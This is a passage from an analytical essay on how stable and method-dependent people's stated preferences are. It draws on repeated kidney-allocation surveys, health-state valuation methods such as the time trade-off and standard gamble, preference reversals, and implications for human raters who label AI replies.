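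$$\text{chance that two answers disagree} = 2p(1-p)$$

Two studies could both be right if one reported that she departs from her usual answer 20% of the time and the other reported that she contradicts herself 32% of the time.

When a study repeats each question only a few times, the share of usual answers also makes people look steadier than they are. The analyst estimates the usual answer from the same data, and one of the two options always gets at least half of the answers. Someone who answers by tossing a coin has a true share of 50%. If they are asked a question twice, their answers match half the time, for a score of 100%, and differ half the time, for a score of 50%, so their average score is 75%.

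| Times asked | Average score of someone who tosses a coin | Average score of someone whose true figure is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 84% |
| 6 | 66% | 81% |
| 10 | 62% | 80% |
| 20 | 59% | 80% |

The rate at which pairs of answers disagree doesn't have this bias.

### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had 404 people judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. The patients differed on up to eight attributes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, so each person judged them between six and ten times. To stop people recognising the pairs, the researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and which side each patient appeared on.

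The researchers chose the six pairs to vary in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In the two with the most trade-offs, four attributes favoured each patient. On average, people changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often on pairs with more trade-offs.

These percentages measure how often people departed from their own usual answer. The chance that two of a person's answers differ can be higher. If everyone wavered equally, a 20% departure rate would mean that two answers differed 32% of the time. If 40% of people chose at random between the two options and the rest never wavered, two answers would differ only 20% of the time. For the least stable pair, the rate of disagreement is therefore between 20% and 32%. It may be higher in the general public, because the 404 people who passed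 the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, out of the 1,410 who began the study, were probably more careful than average.

People changed their answers most often when the weights fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They also changed their answers more often if they used many attributes. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because people who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent.

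Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less. The correlation was weak (−0.12) but very unlikely to be due to chance. Every model is imprecise because it is based on only 60 answers, but this imprecision should affect sessions two days apart as much as sessions a week apart, so it doesn't explain the decline.

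#### How much of the drift is real?

The smaller, earlier study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* analysed one group of 19 people and another of 52, who judged pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the second group, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% on three pairs that divided opinion. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

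Misclicks explain little of this. The second group could confirm or change each choice in a window that appeared after it, and they went back to change their answer less than 2% of the time. The unusual answers also took longer. On one disputed pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual ones.

The researchers fitted each model to a single session and measured how often two models of the same person chose the same patient. For comparison, they did the same with a simulated respondent who always followed one fixed rule.

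| Models compared | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated respondent with a fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |

Even the simulated respondent's models disagreed on 11% to 12% of pairs, so more than half of the disagreement between a real person's models could come from having too few answers. The rest could come from changes in the person's weights or from noise in their answers.

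People's measured agreement with themselves was only about six percentage points higher than their agreement with strangers, but the real gap is probably larger. The comparisons between strangers used models based on each person's answers from all sessions, while the comparisons of people with themselves used models based on single sessions. The single-session models were less precise, which lowered the measured self-agreement.

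### Different people change in different ways

Keswani and colleagues divided their respondents into four groups by splitting them at the median stability of their answers and again at the median stability of their fitted models.

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on their most important attribute |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but started with a more complex approach |
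| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many attributes in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Changed how much each attribute mattered between sessions |

A median split would label half of any population unstable, however steady its members were, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. The last group's pattern is also ambiguous because of how the researchers measured change. They added up the squared differences in each attribute's importance from one session to the next, so the total could never fall. Someone who answered erratically would score as high as someone whose values were moving steadily in one direction. People in this group also answered faster than those in the third group, which suggests some of them were paying less attention.

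The last group's choices were much harder to predict. When each person had their own Bradley–Terry model, built with a small neural network, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. The gap was five points for a single language model trained on everyone's answers, but that model was less accurate for all four groups.

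Better software couldn't remove all of these errors. If someone gives her usual answer 80% of the time, a perfect model of her values will still be wrong about 20% of her answers. But in the last group, models trained on one session predicted answers less accurately the further those answers were from that session. This decline was statistically significant for three of the four training sessions and narrowly missed significance for the fourth. Noise at a constant level would produce a constant error rate, so either these people's values changed or their answers became noisier.

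### Repeated health surveys

Health researchers have repeated discrete choice experiments for the same reason. Gamper, Holzner and colleagues, in *Test-Retest Reliability of Discrete Choice Experiment for Valuations of QLU-C10D Health States*, asked 300 Germans and 305 French people to make 16 choices between health states from a questionnaire for cancer patients, then asked again four to six weeks later. Purba, Hunfeld and colleagues, in *Test-Retest Reliability of EQ-5D-5L Valuation Techniques*, interviewed 226 Indonesians twice, two weeks apart, with seven pairs of EQ-5D-5L states each time. *Discrete choice experiment with duration versus time trade-off* reports a similar test for another health questionnaire, the SF-6Dv2.

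These studies report how often people gave the same answer when asked again. The last column of the table converts this into an estimate of how often people give their usual answer, so that the results can be compared with the kidney studies. The conversion assumes that this rate is the same for every person and every question.

| Survey | Same choice both times | Equivalent share of usual answers |
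|---|---|---|
| Cancer questionnaire, Germany | 80.2% | 89% |
| Cancer questionnaire, France | 70.6% | 82% |
| EQ-5D-5L, Indonesia | 72.5% | 84% |
| SF-6Dv2 | 76.4% | 86% |

People were about as steady in these surveys as in the harder kidney choices, even though the gaps between sittings were often longer.

Gamper and colleagues conclude that their survey measures stable preferences rather than guesses or passing moods. The fitted values partly support this conclusion. Between the two sittings, the average value of a health state differed by 0.08 in Germany and 0.05 in France. These differences are small compared with the distance between full health and death, but about as large as the smallest difference that matters on the EQ-5D's scale.

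Purba and colleagues are more doubtful. In their survey, the relative importance of the five areas of health, as measured by forced choices, changed between the two interviews, while the time trade-off gave similar values for 82 of 86 states. They recommend relying on the time trade-off. Their comparison may be a little unfair to the forced choices, because each time trade-off result is an average for a single state from only about 26 people, so even a fairly large change could fail to reach statistical significance.

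#### Steady groups of unsteady people

The share of a group choosing each option can stay the same while many of its members change their answers. *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents* describes a survey that repeated one question, with two options and a way to opt out. The share choosing each option hardly changed, yet only 57.9% of respondents gave the same answer both times. About as many people must have switched to each option as switched away from it.

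Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, found the same contrast with a method that asks people directly how important each area of health is. They surveyed 220 Germans twice, two weeks apart. Only 42% put the same area first both times, but the group's average values were similar. People were fairly reliable in repeating the survey's one forced choice, between the worst state of health and being dead. They were much less consistent when placing the worst state on a scale, where the correlation between their two placements was only 0.12 (1 would mean perfect agreement).

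Random changes in people's answers largely cancel out in a national value set based on a thousand people, but not in an AI that is supposed to reflect the values of one doctor or patient. Averaging also doesn't help if everyone's answers change in the same direction. For example, news of a scandal about alcohol and transplants in the week of the survey could change how much weight a whole country gives to drinking.

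### Why people change their answers

The simplest explanation for changed answers, which the Bradley–Terry model assumes, is that people have fixed values and make random errors. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff argued that people often have no ready-made preference for an unfamiliar choice and construct one while answering, from whatever considerations come to mind.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse made the stronger claim that many people have no opinion at all on the questions surveys ask. According to *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), he found that on several political issues, the same people's answers months apart were only weakly related. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. The economist Charles Plott proposed, more optimistically, that people have underlying preferences but need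 practice, feedback and a reason to care before their choices reflect them.

| Explanation | What repeated choices should look like |
|---|---|
| Fixed values and random error | Changes occur mainly in close calls and are as common after minutes as after weeks |
| Preferences constructed while answering | Changes are more common when wording, order or recent experience brings different considerations to mind |
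| No opinion | Answers are close to a coin toss, even after minutes |
| Preferences discovered through practice | Changes are common at first, then answers settle down |

The kidney studies largely rule out the idea that people have no opinion. Someone who answered a question 20 times by tossing a coin would give their more frequent answer 59% of the time on average. People gave theirs 86% to 88% of the time on the disputed pairs and at least 99% of the time on the easy ones, though a few individuals came close to a coin toss on the disputed pairs.

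The health surveys are more compatible with Converse's explanation. The French figure of 70.6% could mean that everyone gives their usual answer 82% of the time. It could also mean that people toss a coin on 59% of the questions and always give the same answer to the others. Asking a third time wouldn't distinguish these patterns, since both predict that all three answers would match 56% of the time.

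Fixed values and random error explain most of the kidney studies' results, including why participants changed their answers mostly when the choice was close. They don't explain why models fitted to different sessions agreed less as the time between sessions grew.

Constructed preferences could explain that, because different considerations may come to mind on different days, and could also explain why people who used many attributes wavered more. But people with fixed values would waver in hard cases too, so repeated questions alone can't distinguish the two explanations. Both kidney studies also changed the order of the attributes every time, so a respondent who gave more weight to whatever came first would have seemed to change her mind even if time had no effect on her. Experiments that deliberately change the wording or context provide stronger evidence that preferences are constructed.

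Plott's explanation fits the 196 people in Keswani and colleagues' first two groups, who came to rely more on one attribute. They may have been learning what mattered to them, but they may equally have been bored, since looking at one attribute takes less effort than weighing eight. Plott also expected people to learn from feedback, and a survey about imaginary patients gives none. Asking the same people again after several months would be one way to tell learning from boredom. If they had learned what they valued, they should still rely on that attribute, but if they had been bored, they should go back to considering more attributes.

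The evidence suggests that most people have values firm enough to settle easy cases, but their answers are noisy in close ones, and some people's weights shift within two weeks. A developer can use forced choices, but shouldn't treat a single answer to a close case as settled.

### Raters who train AI

Developers who collect comparisons of AI replies rarely ask a rater the same question twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an exception, in which ten people compared pairs of replies again after three days. They could also rate the two replies as about the same. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons, the rate we would expect from someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% when the first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight, but with so few comparisons this difference could be due to chance.

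The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models. This gives cleaner data, but it removes many of the informative close calls.

Ghafouri and colleagues studied a larger set of ratings, in which 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. They first grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, they then calculated

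$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

A rater who gives similar scores to all requests about self-harm has a low ratio. If the scores within a theme vary as much as the rater's scores in general, the ratio is about 1.

To see whether inconsistent raters affect the outcome, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and recorded whether most scored it above the middle of the scale, which counted as harmful. They then drew only from the more consistent half of the raters. This changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters also scored requests about 13 points higher on average, so dropping the others would make an AI stricter.

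This shows that the choice of raters matters, but it isn't good evidence that the dropped raters had no real opinions. The ratio doesn't compare repeated answers to the same question. Someone who thinks carefully about each case might score one request about self-harm at 10 because the person is seeking help and another at 95 because the person is seeking a method, and would look inconsistent as a result. Using only the less consistent half of the raters also changed the verdicts on 11 requests, compared with 17 for the more consistent half. Dropping half of the raters at random would be a useful further comparison.

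The same work has more direct evidence from another dataset, in which some people rated identical exchanges more than once. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers examined 44 cases in which identical exchanges got scores at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 of them reflected no real preference, mostly because the content gave people so little to judge. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so they can't be used to estimate how often raters contradict themselves.

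Ratings also differ from forced choices. If a rater gives two replies 60 and 80 one day and 40 and 60 the next, both scores have fallen by 20 points, but the rater prefers the second reply both times. But if two scores are nearly equal, a drop from 52 to 48 in one of them could reverse a forced choice. A developer therefore can't infer from the 18.6% how many pairwise labels would change. Ghafouri and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters this way improves a reward model (a later section covers the effect of wrong labels).

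For both kinds of data, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, until there are 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to identify someone who answers at random, but not to rank careful raters by reliability. If a rater's true rate of agreement is 80%, the rate measured from 20 repeats could easily be between about 62% and 98%.

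### When someone changes their mind for a reason

Suppose a woman gives dependents a weight of 0.30 on Monday. During the week she talks to a childless friend who is waiting for a kidney, and decides that patients shouldn't lose their place for having no children. On Friday, she gives dependents a weight of zero. An analyst who pools the two sessions will estimate a weight of about 0.15, which she didn't hold on either day.

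The hospital should use Friday's answers because she had a reason for changing them. It should do the same if she had misunderstood the question on Monday, for instance by thinking that "dependents" included pets. Pooling the two days' answers would be sensible if they had changed for no reason, because averaging reduces noise.

Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone don't reveal which kind of change occurred. Some training methods give recent answers more weight, which would suit this woman but not someone who had lost interest by Friday and was choosing by whatever attribute came first. To tell the two cases apart, a designer could show people their conflicting answers, ask which one they stand by and why, and repeat the question a week later to see whether the new answer lasts.

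Asking for reasons can change people's minds, as it did for two interviewees in the kidney allocation study. I think a hospital should accept such changes if they last, because a view someone has had to defend is a better basis for allocating kidneys than a first impression. But a follow-up question that gives only the reasons for choosing the childless patient could push many people toward that choice, so the designer should present the reasons for both answers and publish the wording.

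## Asking another way: weights that depend on the method

A person can give steady answers to one kind of question and different, equally steady answers to another. Instead of showing people pairs of patients, the hospital could ask them how many extra life years would make up for having no dependents, or ask them to score each patient out of 100. If people have fixed exchange rates and the analyst interprets every answer correctly, all three surveys should produce the same rates. Economists call this requirement procedure invariance. Health researchers have tested it for decades, because they can value the same states of health using the standard gamble, the time trade-off (TTO), the rating scale or the discrete choice experiment.

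### How far the values differ

The standard gamble usually gives a health state a higher value than the time trade-off (TTO) does, as Bleichrodt (2002) points out in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities*. Rating scales usually give a lower value than either.

Even small changes to one method can change the values it produces. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk* (Bleichrodt et al., 2007) cites a study in which the value of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure. All the procedures should have given the same number under expected utility theory, which says that a gamble is worth the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Curing that state for ten years would gain 5.2 QALYs at the lowest value and 2.0 at the highest.

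Ramos-Goñi, Rivero-Arias and colleagues (2013) had 400 people in Barcelona complete both forced choices and a version of the TTO (*Dealing with the health state 'dead' when using discrete choice experiments*). Across all 3,125 EQ-5D-5L states, the typical gap (root mean square) between the two sets of values was 0.47. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers stretched the forced-choice scale so that the worst state had the same value under both methods. Much of the disagreement was therefore about where dead lies on the scale, rather than which aspects of health matter most.

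These gaps are probably larger than usual, because the TTO part of the survey confused many respondents and the fitted model valued a slight problem with walking at only about 0.5, a result that Ramos-Goñi and colleagues call ridiculous. But even a much smaller gap would exceed the smallest difference that matters on the EQ-5D's scale.

### Why the standard gamble and the time trade-off differ

The traditional explanation is that people care less about distant years than near ones. Suppose a woman counts each of the next five years fully and each of the five after that as half a year. Ten years in full health are worth 7.5 to her. If a state of health is truly worth 0.8, ten years in it are worth 6. Seven healthy years are also worth 6 (five full years and two halves), so she finds the two lives equal and the TTO gives the state a value of 0.7. The standard gamble avoids this error because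 both non-fatal outcomes last the same length of time.

Bleichrodt argues that this can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the standard gamble should match people's other choices at least as well as the TTO does, but several studies found that the TTO matched them better. He adds three more influences.

| Influence | Effect on standard gamble values | Effect on TTO values |
|---|---|---|
| Caring less about later years | None | Lowers them |
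| Treating high probabilities as lower than they are | Usually raises them | None |
| Loss aversion | Raises them | Raises them |
| Scale compatibility | Unclear | Raises them |

People tend to treat probabilities above about 35% as smaller than they are. In Bleichrodt's example, a man finds a 70% chance of full health just good enough to risk death, but he acts as if the chance were 55%. The standard gamble therefore gives his state of health a value of 0.70, when it is worth 0.55 to him.

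Loss aversion means that a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Suppose a state is worth 0.6 to a woman who counts losses double. If she compares the gamble with staying as she is, she stands to gain 0.4 with probability *p* or lose 0.6 by dying. She finds the options equal when

$$0.4p = 2 \times 0.6(1-p)$$

which makes *p* 0.75, so the method overstates the value by 0.15. In a TTO she gives up years of life to gain health, and loss aversion makes her reluctant to give up many. If the interviewer turned the question round, and asked how many years in the poor state would match six healthy ones, she would be giving up health to gain years. Loss aversion would then lower the value instead of raising it.

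Scale compatibility means that people pay more attention to whatever their answer is measured in. A TTO answer is a number of years, so people give length of life more weight than they otherwise would. The effect on the standard gamble is unclear because the answer is a probability and the question contains three: the certainty of the poor state, the chance of full health and the chance of death. Attention to the certainty of the poor state or the chance of death raises the value, while attention to the chance of full health lowers it.

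The TTO may therefore do well because its errors happen to cancel. Bleichrodt cites an earlier experiment in which TTO values agreed best with people's preferences when the analyst did not correct for people caring less about later years. If the errors cancel, correcting only one would make the values less accurate. He calls the evidence tentative. Errors that cancel on average may also still be large for an individual.

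### Forced choices lean towards the most important attribute

People also weigh attributes differently depending on the method. *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (Tversky, Sattath and Slovic 2012, first published in 1988) compared choosing with matching, in which people fill in a missing number to make two options equally good. One problem concerned road safety in a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year.

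| | Deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

About two-thirds of the people who had to choose picked X. Other people saw the table without the cost of X and said what cost would make the two programmes equally good. Only about 4% of this second group gave an answer that implied they preferred X at $55 million.

Programme X saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $610,000 per life. Most of the choices imply that a life is worth more than that, and nearly all the matching answers imply it is worth less. An analyst with only one set of answers would see a clear majority and no sign of a problem.

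Tversky and colleagues call this the prominence effect. The more important attribute counts for more in choosing than in matching, because a person choosing needs only a reason to favour one option, and "it saves more lives" is easy to defend. Filling in a number requires them to work out how much of one attribute makes up for a given amount of the other. The effect is like a mild form of lexicographic responding. It is especially awkward for a forced-choice survey because people are most likely to look for a simple reason when the attributes nearly balance, and those pairs are the most informative.

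Scale compatibility could also explain the road-safety result, because people gave their matching answers in dollars, which may have drawn their attention to cost. Fischer and Hawkins's experiment on student apartments, in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (1993), helps separate this explanation from the prominence effect. Price was the more important attribute, and people also gave their matching answers as prices, so scale compatibility should have made price count for more in matching. But 55% preferred the cheaper apartment when choosing, compared with 31% when matching, so the prominence effect was apparently stronger. When people rated the options instead, the more important attribute got less weight than in choosing but more than in matching.

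#### A moral example that fits less neatly

The same kind of gap appears in moral judgements. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked people which of two cancer programmes was more ethical to fund. One saved more patients, and the other spared patients a symptom such as chest pain or migraine. People preferred the more effective programme in 57% of choices, 62% of ratings and 85% of matching answers, in which they said how effective a programme would need to be to match the other. The same pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which students answered both kinds of question about two weeks apart.

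The prominence effect should make the more important attribute count for more in choosing than in matching. Here survival counted for less, so it is hard to call this a prominence effect without assuming that people think sparing patients a migraine is more important than saving their lives. Lemli and Landy suggest that vivid suffering may be the more prominent attribute because people can judge it without comparing numbers. Scale compatibility is a simpler explanation, since the matching answers were survival rates. The exact percentages are also uncertain, because the researchers excluded 102 of 251 people from the first experiment for failing a comprehension check and left out answers that expressed indifference.

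So the designer of a kidney survey can't predict which way forced choices will lean just by deciding which attribute ought to matter most.

### Preferences that reverse

A preference reversal occurs when one method puts A ahead of B and another puts B ahead of A. In *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, Neumann-Böhme, Lipman and colleagues (2021) looked for reversals among 248 students of medicine and economics, who recommended a treatment for a terminally ill patient. One treatment had a high chance of a moderate gain in life, and the other had a low chance of a large gain. The students chose between the treatments and also said how many certain years in perfect health would be as good as each one.

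In the health scenario, 59% of students chose the safer treatment but gave the riskier one a higher value. If these were only slips, some of the 24 students who chose the riskier treatment should have given the safer one a higher value, but none did. Medical training didn't make reversals less common, since about 60% of the medical students reversed their preferences, the same as the economists.

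Scale compatibility is one explanation, because answering in years draws attention to the large gain. *Reducing preference reversals* (Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues, 2018) describes another, which requires only that people be unsure how much each option is worth to them. Suppose a man is indifferent between an 80% chance of €20 and a 20% chance of €90. He can't sensibly value the first gamble at more than €20, but he could value the second at anything up to €90. If he is unsure, he might name anything from €10 to €16 for the first and from €12 to €30 for the second. He will usually name a higher amount for the second, even though he has no preference between them.

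Neither explanation covers a more troubling reversal among Dutch students, reported in *Preference Reversals* (Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1997). The researchers asked 48 women to imagine living with breast cancer that had spread, and 34 preferred 25 years of it to 50. One later changed her mind. The researchers asked the other 33 how many healthy years would be as good as each option, and 23 gave a higher number for the 50 years, the option they liked less.

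Different weights on health and length of life can't produce this result, because the two lives differ only in length. The women seem to have used a rule of thumb, taking a fixed fraction of whatever duration they heard. On average, they and a group of high-school students who reversed in the same way valued the 50 years at 27.2 healthy years and the 25 years at 13.9, both about 55% of the time spent ill. Living for 50 years with that disease is unrealistic, but Stalmeier and colleagues found similar reversals with frequent migraines.

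### Where dead lies on the scale

Forced choices between states of health also can't show how far any state is from being dead, however carefully people answer. They show only how far apart the states are. QALYs need the distance from being dead because they compare better health with longer life. Someone has to supply it through scale anchoring, which fixes dead at 0 and full health at 1.

Suppose a discrete choice experiment gives full health a score of 0, state X a score of −2 and the worst state −6. If dead has a score of *d*, the value of any state with score *s* is

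$$v = \frac{s - d}{0 - d}$$

The table shows what happens for two positions of dead.

| | Dead at −4 | Dead at −8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of state X | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value of the worst state | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| QALYs from curing X for ten years | 5 | 2.5 |
| QALYs from ten more years of life in X | 5 | 7.5 |
| QALYs from ten more years in the worst state | −5 | 2.5 |

Both columns fit the same forced choices. In each, the worst state is three times as far from full health as X is, so the exchange rates between aspects of health don't change. But moving dead from −4 to −8 halves the benefit of the cure, which doubles its cost per QALY, and makes extending life in X look 50% more valuable. Keeping someone alive in the worst state also goes from counting as a harm to counting as a benefit.

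#### Adding length of life to the choices

One solution is to give each option a duration, as Bansback and colleagues did in their British survey. Their model assumes that each year adds the same amount to an option's score, so a life of no years scores zero whatever the health it would have been lived in. Dead is therefore at zero, and nobody has to think about a state called "dead". The value of a state is

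$$v = 1 + \frac{\text{sum of the weights on its problems}}{\text{weight on a year in full health}}$$

Suppose a year in full health has a weight of 0.40 and the weights on a state's problems add up to −0.10. The state then has a value of 1 − 0.10/0.40, or 0.75. A state is as bad as being dead when its problems cancel the whole value of the year.

This avoids a separate task, but it assumes that value grows in proportion to time. The women who preferred 25 years of cancer to 50 don't fit that assumption. They may see some value in the early years but think each year beyond some limit makes the life worse. The state could then rank above being dead in a survey that used short lives and below it in one that used long lives.

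#### Asking about dead directly

Ramos-Goñi and colleagues had each person compare ten pairs of states and also say whether each state was worse than being dead, which gives being dead its own score in the model. But about half of the respondents never called any state worse than being dead, and some of them may have religious objections to doing so. The answers from this half show that being dead lies below every state in the survey, but not how far below, so they raise the same problem as answers from people who never trade off.

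The researchers therefore fitted the model again using only the 195 people who had called at least one state worse than dead. They also tried taking the value of the worst state from the TTO, in which people compared some number of healthy years with ten healthy years followed by five in the state. Someone who considers the second life equal to 12 healthy years values the state at 2/5, or 0.4, while someone who considers it equal to eight values the state at −0.4.

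| How the researchers placed dead | Value of the worst state | QALYs from curing it for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about dead, all respondents | 0.100 | 9.0 |
| Questions about dead, only those who called some state worse than dead | −0.004 | 10.0 |
| Value borrowed from the TTO | −0.535 | 15.4 |

The first two results are fairly close, though the second leaves out everyone with the most favourable view of being alive. The third is affected by everything that influences the TTO, including the confusion in this survey. Ramos-Goñi and colleagues suggest that one reason for the low values is that the TTO never told people they were placing a state below dead, which they did more often than when they had to say so outright.

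#### Using a rating scale

Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*, took a quicker approach. After a set of forced choices, 1,450 people in the UK marked full health, the worst state and dead on a line from 0 to 100. The researchers converted each person's marks into a value for the worst state:

$$v = \frac{\text{mark for worst state} - \text{mark for dead}}{\text{mark for full health} - \text{mark for dead}}$$

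The average value of the worst state was −0.119, which is worse than dead. But one person had put full health at 100, dead at 99 and the worst state at 10, which gives a value of −89. When Webb and colleagues removed the eight most influential respondents, about one in 180, the average rose to 0.102, which is better than dead. Removing the 163 people who had failed a dominance test hardly changed the average, so the usual check for careless answers would not have caught the problem.

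The instability comes from dividing by a very small number. The average marks were 92.4 for full health, 19.2 for the worst state and 7.1 for dead. Putting these averages into the formula gives 0.14 without excluding anyone. An analyst should decide between the two calculations before seeing the data, since the choice affects every value in the set.

The survey also shows that people can give similar weights to the areas of health while disagreeing about whether the worst state is worse than being dead. The 347 people who marked that state below dead gave the five areas much the same weights in their forced choices as the other 1,103 did, with no significant differences.

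*The Impact of Different DCE-Based Approaches When Anchoring Utility Scores* (2016) used data from two surveys that included both durations and a dead option to test four ways of placing "dead" on the utility scale. All four ranked the health states in the same order, but they gave different sizes for the losses from ill health and different shares of states valued as worse than dead. A hospital could use any of the four to rank patients by their health, but a health service that has to weigh cures against longer lives needs a reason to prefer one.

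### Rating AI replies and choosing between them

An AI developer can likewise ask raters to score each reply from 1 to 7 or to pick the better of two replies. The developer can turn scores into choices by assuming that a rater prefers the reply with the higher score, but the same rater might have picked the other reply if asked to choose.

Suppose one reply about a medicine is warm and clear but leaves out a dangerous interaction with alcohol, and another is blunt but mentions it. A rater who sees the replies separately may give the first a 6 and the second a 5, because nothing in the first shows that a warning is missing. Seeing the replies side by side makes the omission obvious, so the rater chooses the second.

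Psychologists call an attribute more evaluable when people can judge it without a comparison. Lemli and Landy tested this and found that people gave a programme's effectiveness more weight when they rated two programmes together than when they rated them one after the other. Both conditions used ratings, so the response scale can't explain the difference. If people who rate AI behave the same way, they will give more weight to qualities that are easy to judge alone, such as tone, when they score responses separately, and more weight to qualities that show up only as a difference when they compare responses. Comparisons aren't always better, because they can also make a trivial difference stand out.

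A developer can check whether the method affects the results by having the same raters score and compare the same replies on different days. Raters sometimes contradict themselves even when they repeat the same task, so the developer should also have them repeat some comparisons and see whether switching to scores produces more disagreement than repeating does. Scores allow ties, which a forced choice would turn into preferences, so the analyst should count ties separately.

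Forced choices between replies have a problem similar to the one with "dead". They show which reply is better, but not whether either is good enough to send. If two replies score 2 and 1, sending nothing could score 1.5, so that only the first is worth sending, or 3, so that neither is. A developer can find out by including "no reply" among the options or by asking raters which replies are acceptable. As with "dead", the answer may depend on which method the developer uses.

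### Which answer to use

Some economists defend the standard gamble because expected utility is still the leading theory of how people ought to choose under risk. Bleichrodt replies that finding out what people value is a descriptive task. If people's answers don't follow the theory, using the theory to interpret them gives the wrong values, however good it is as advice. This seems right, but it doesn't identify a better method. Abellan-Perpiñan, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009) note that there is no consensus on which method to prefer.

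The case for the TTO is that its values fit people's direct choices better than the standard gamble's do. That is useful evidence against the standard gamble, but it relies on the assumption that direct choices show what people truly value. If forced choices exaggerate the weight of the most important attribute, a method could agree with them because it exaggerates that weight too.

Analysts can also model the influences and correct for them. An analyst who knew that a person treats a 70% chance as 55% could use 55% in the calculation instead. Such corrections need good estimates of each influence, and it can be hard to tell whether they have helped. In *Time preference bias in Time Trade Off*, van der Pol and Roux adjusted TTO values for how much people care about later years, which changed the values by about 0.03 on average. Their consistency test gave the same result with and without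 the adjustment.

In *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, Mellers, Weber and colleagues report a more hopeful result. People's choices between apartments didn't match their ratings, but a single set of underlying values could explain both if people changed their strategy, or the weight they gave each attribute, from one task to the other. This suggests that people have stable views about, say, how much worse a long walk to campus is than a short one. But if the weights on distance and rent vary with the task, so does the amount of extra rent a shorter walk is worth to them, which is what the survey was meant to find.

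Researchers can also change the questions so that the methods agree more often. Neumann-Böhme and colleagues replaced the open question about healthy years with a list of choices between the treatment and a rising number of guaranteed years. Reversals in the health scenario fell from 59% to about 50%. Pinto-Prades and colleagues went further by mixing the choices for different states, so that people couldn't see that a series was closing in on a point of indifference. This also reduced reversals, perhaps because people who know they are supposed to make two options equal think differently from people who are simply choosing.

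The two methods may agree more only because both now reflect the habits people have when they choose. Greater agreement isn't guaranteed either. In *New evidence of preference reversals in health utility measurement*, Bleichrodt and Pinto-Prades (2009) found a reversal between two sets of choices about health after a stroke, with no matching involved. Researchers also can't count on respondents to resolve the contradiction. When Stalmeier and colleagues pointed out the reversals to seven of the women who had made them, only one changed her answers, and not by enough to remove the reversal.

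The hospital can at least measure how far its own forced choices shift the exchange rate between dependents and life years. It could ask one group to choose between a patient with one more dependent and a patient who would gain four more life years, and ask another group how many extra life years would make the two patients equal. If 65% of the first group choose the patient with the dependent and 30% of the second group name a figure above four, the two methods put the exchange rate on opposite sides of four. Repeating the test with two, six and eight life years would show roughly where each method puts the rate. The hospital could then see which patients change places on the waiting list when it switches from one rate to the other.

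## Validating the weights

If choosing and matching put the exchange rate between dependents and life years on opposite sides of four, comparing the two methods can't show which is right. The hospital has to check its weights against something other than the answers it fitted them to. The table lists three ways to do this.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survey answers that the analyst set aside | A model that is too simple or rests on too few answers | Anything that distorts all the survey's answers alike |
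| Predict what people do outside the survey | Gaps between what people say and what they do | Behaviour that people themselves regret |
| Let outsiders examine the data and the model | Careless answers, faulty statistics, undisclosed decisions | Careful answers to a misleading question |

### More answers from the same survey

The easiest check is to set some answers aside, fit the weights to the rest and see how many of the set-aside answers they predict. In the heart-transplant study, the weights correctly predicted about three-quarters of these answers.

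But a survey can pass this test even when its design has distorted every answer. In an earlier example, a year of waiting had a weight of 0.20 when waits ranged up to five years and 0.10 when they ranged up to ten. Suppose one patient has waited four years longer and the other would gain six more life years, each with a weight of 0.10. The five-year survey's weights predict that 55% of people will choose the patient who has waited longer, and further answers from that survey will confirm it. In the ten-year survey, only 45% would choose that patient.

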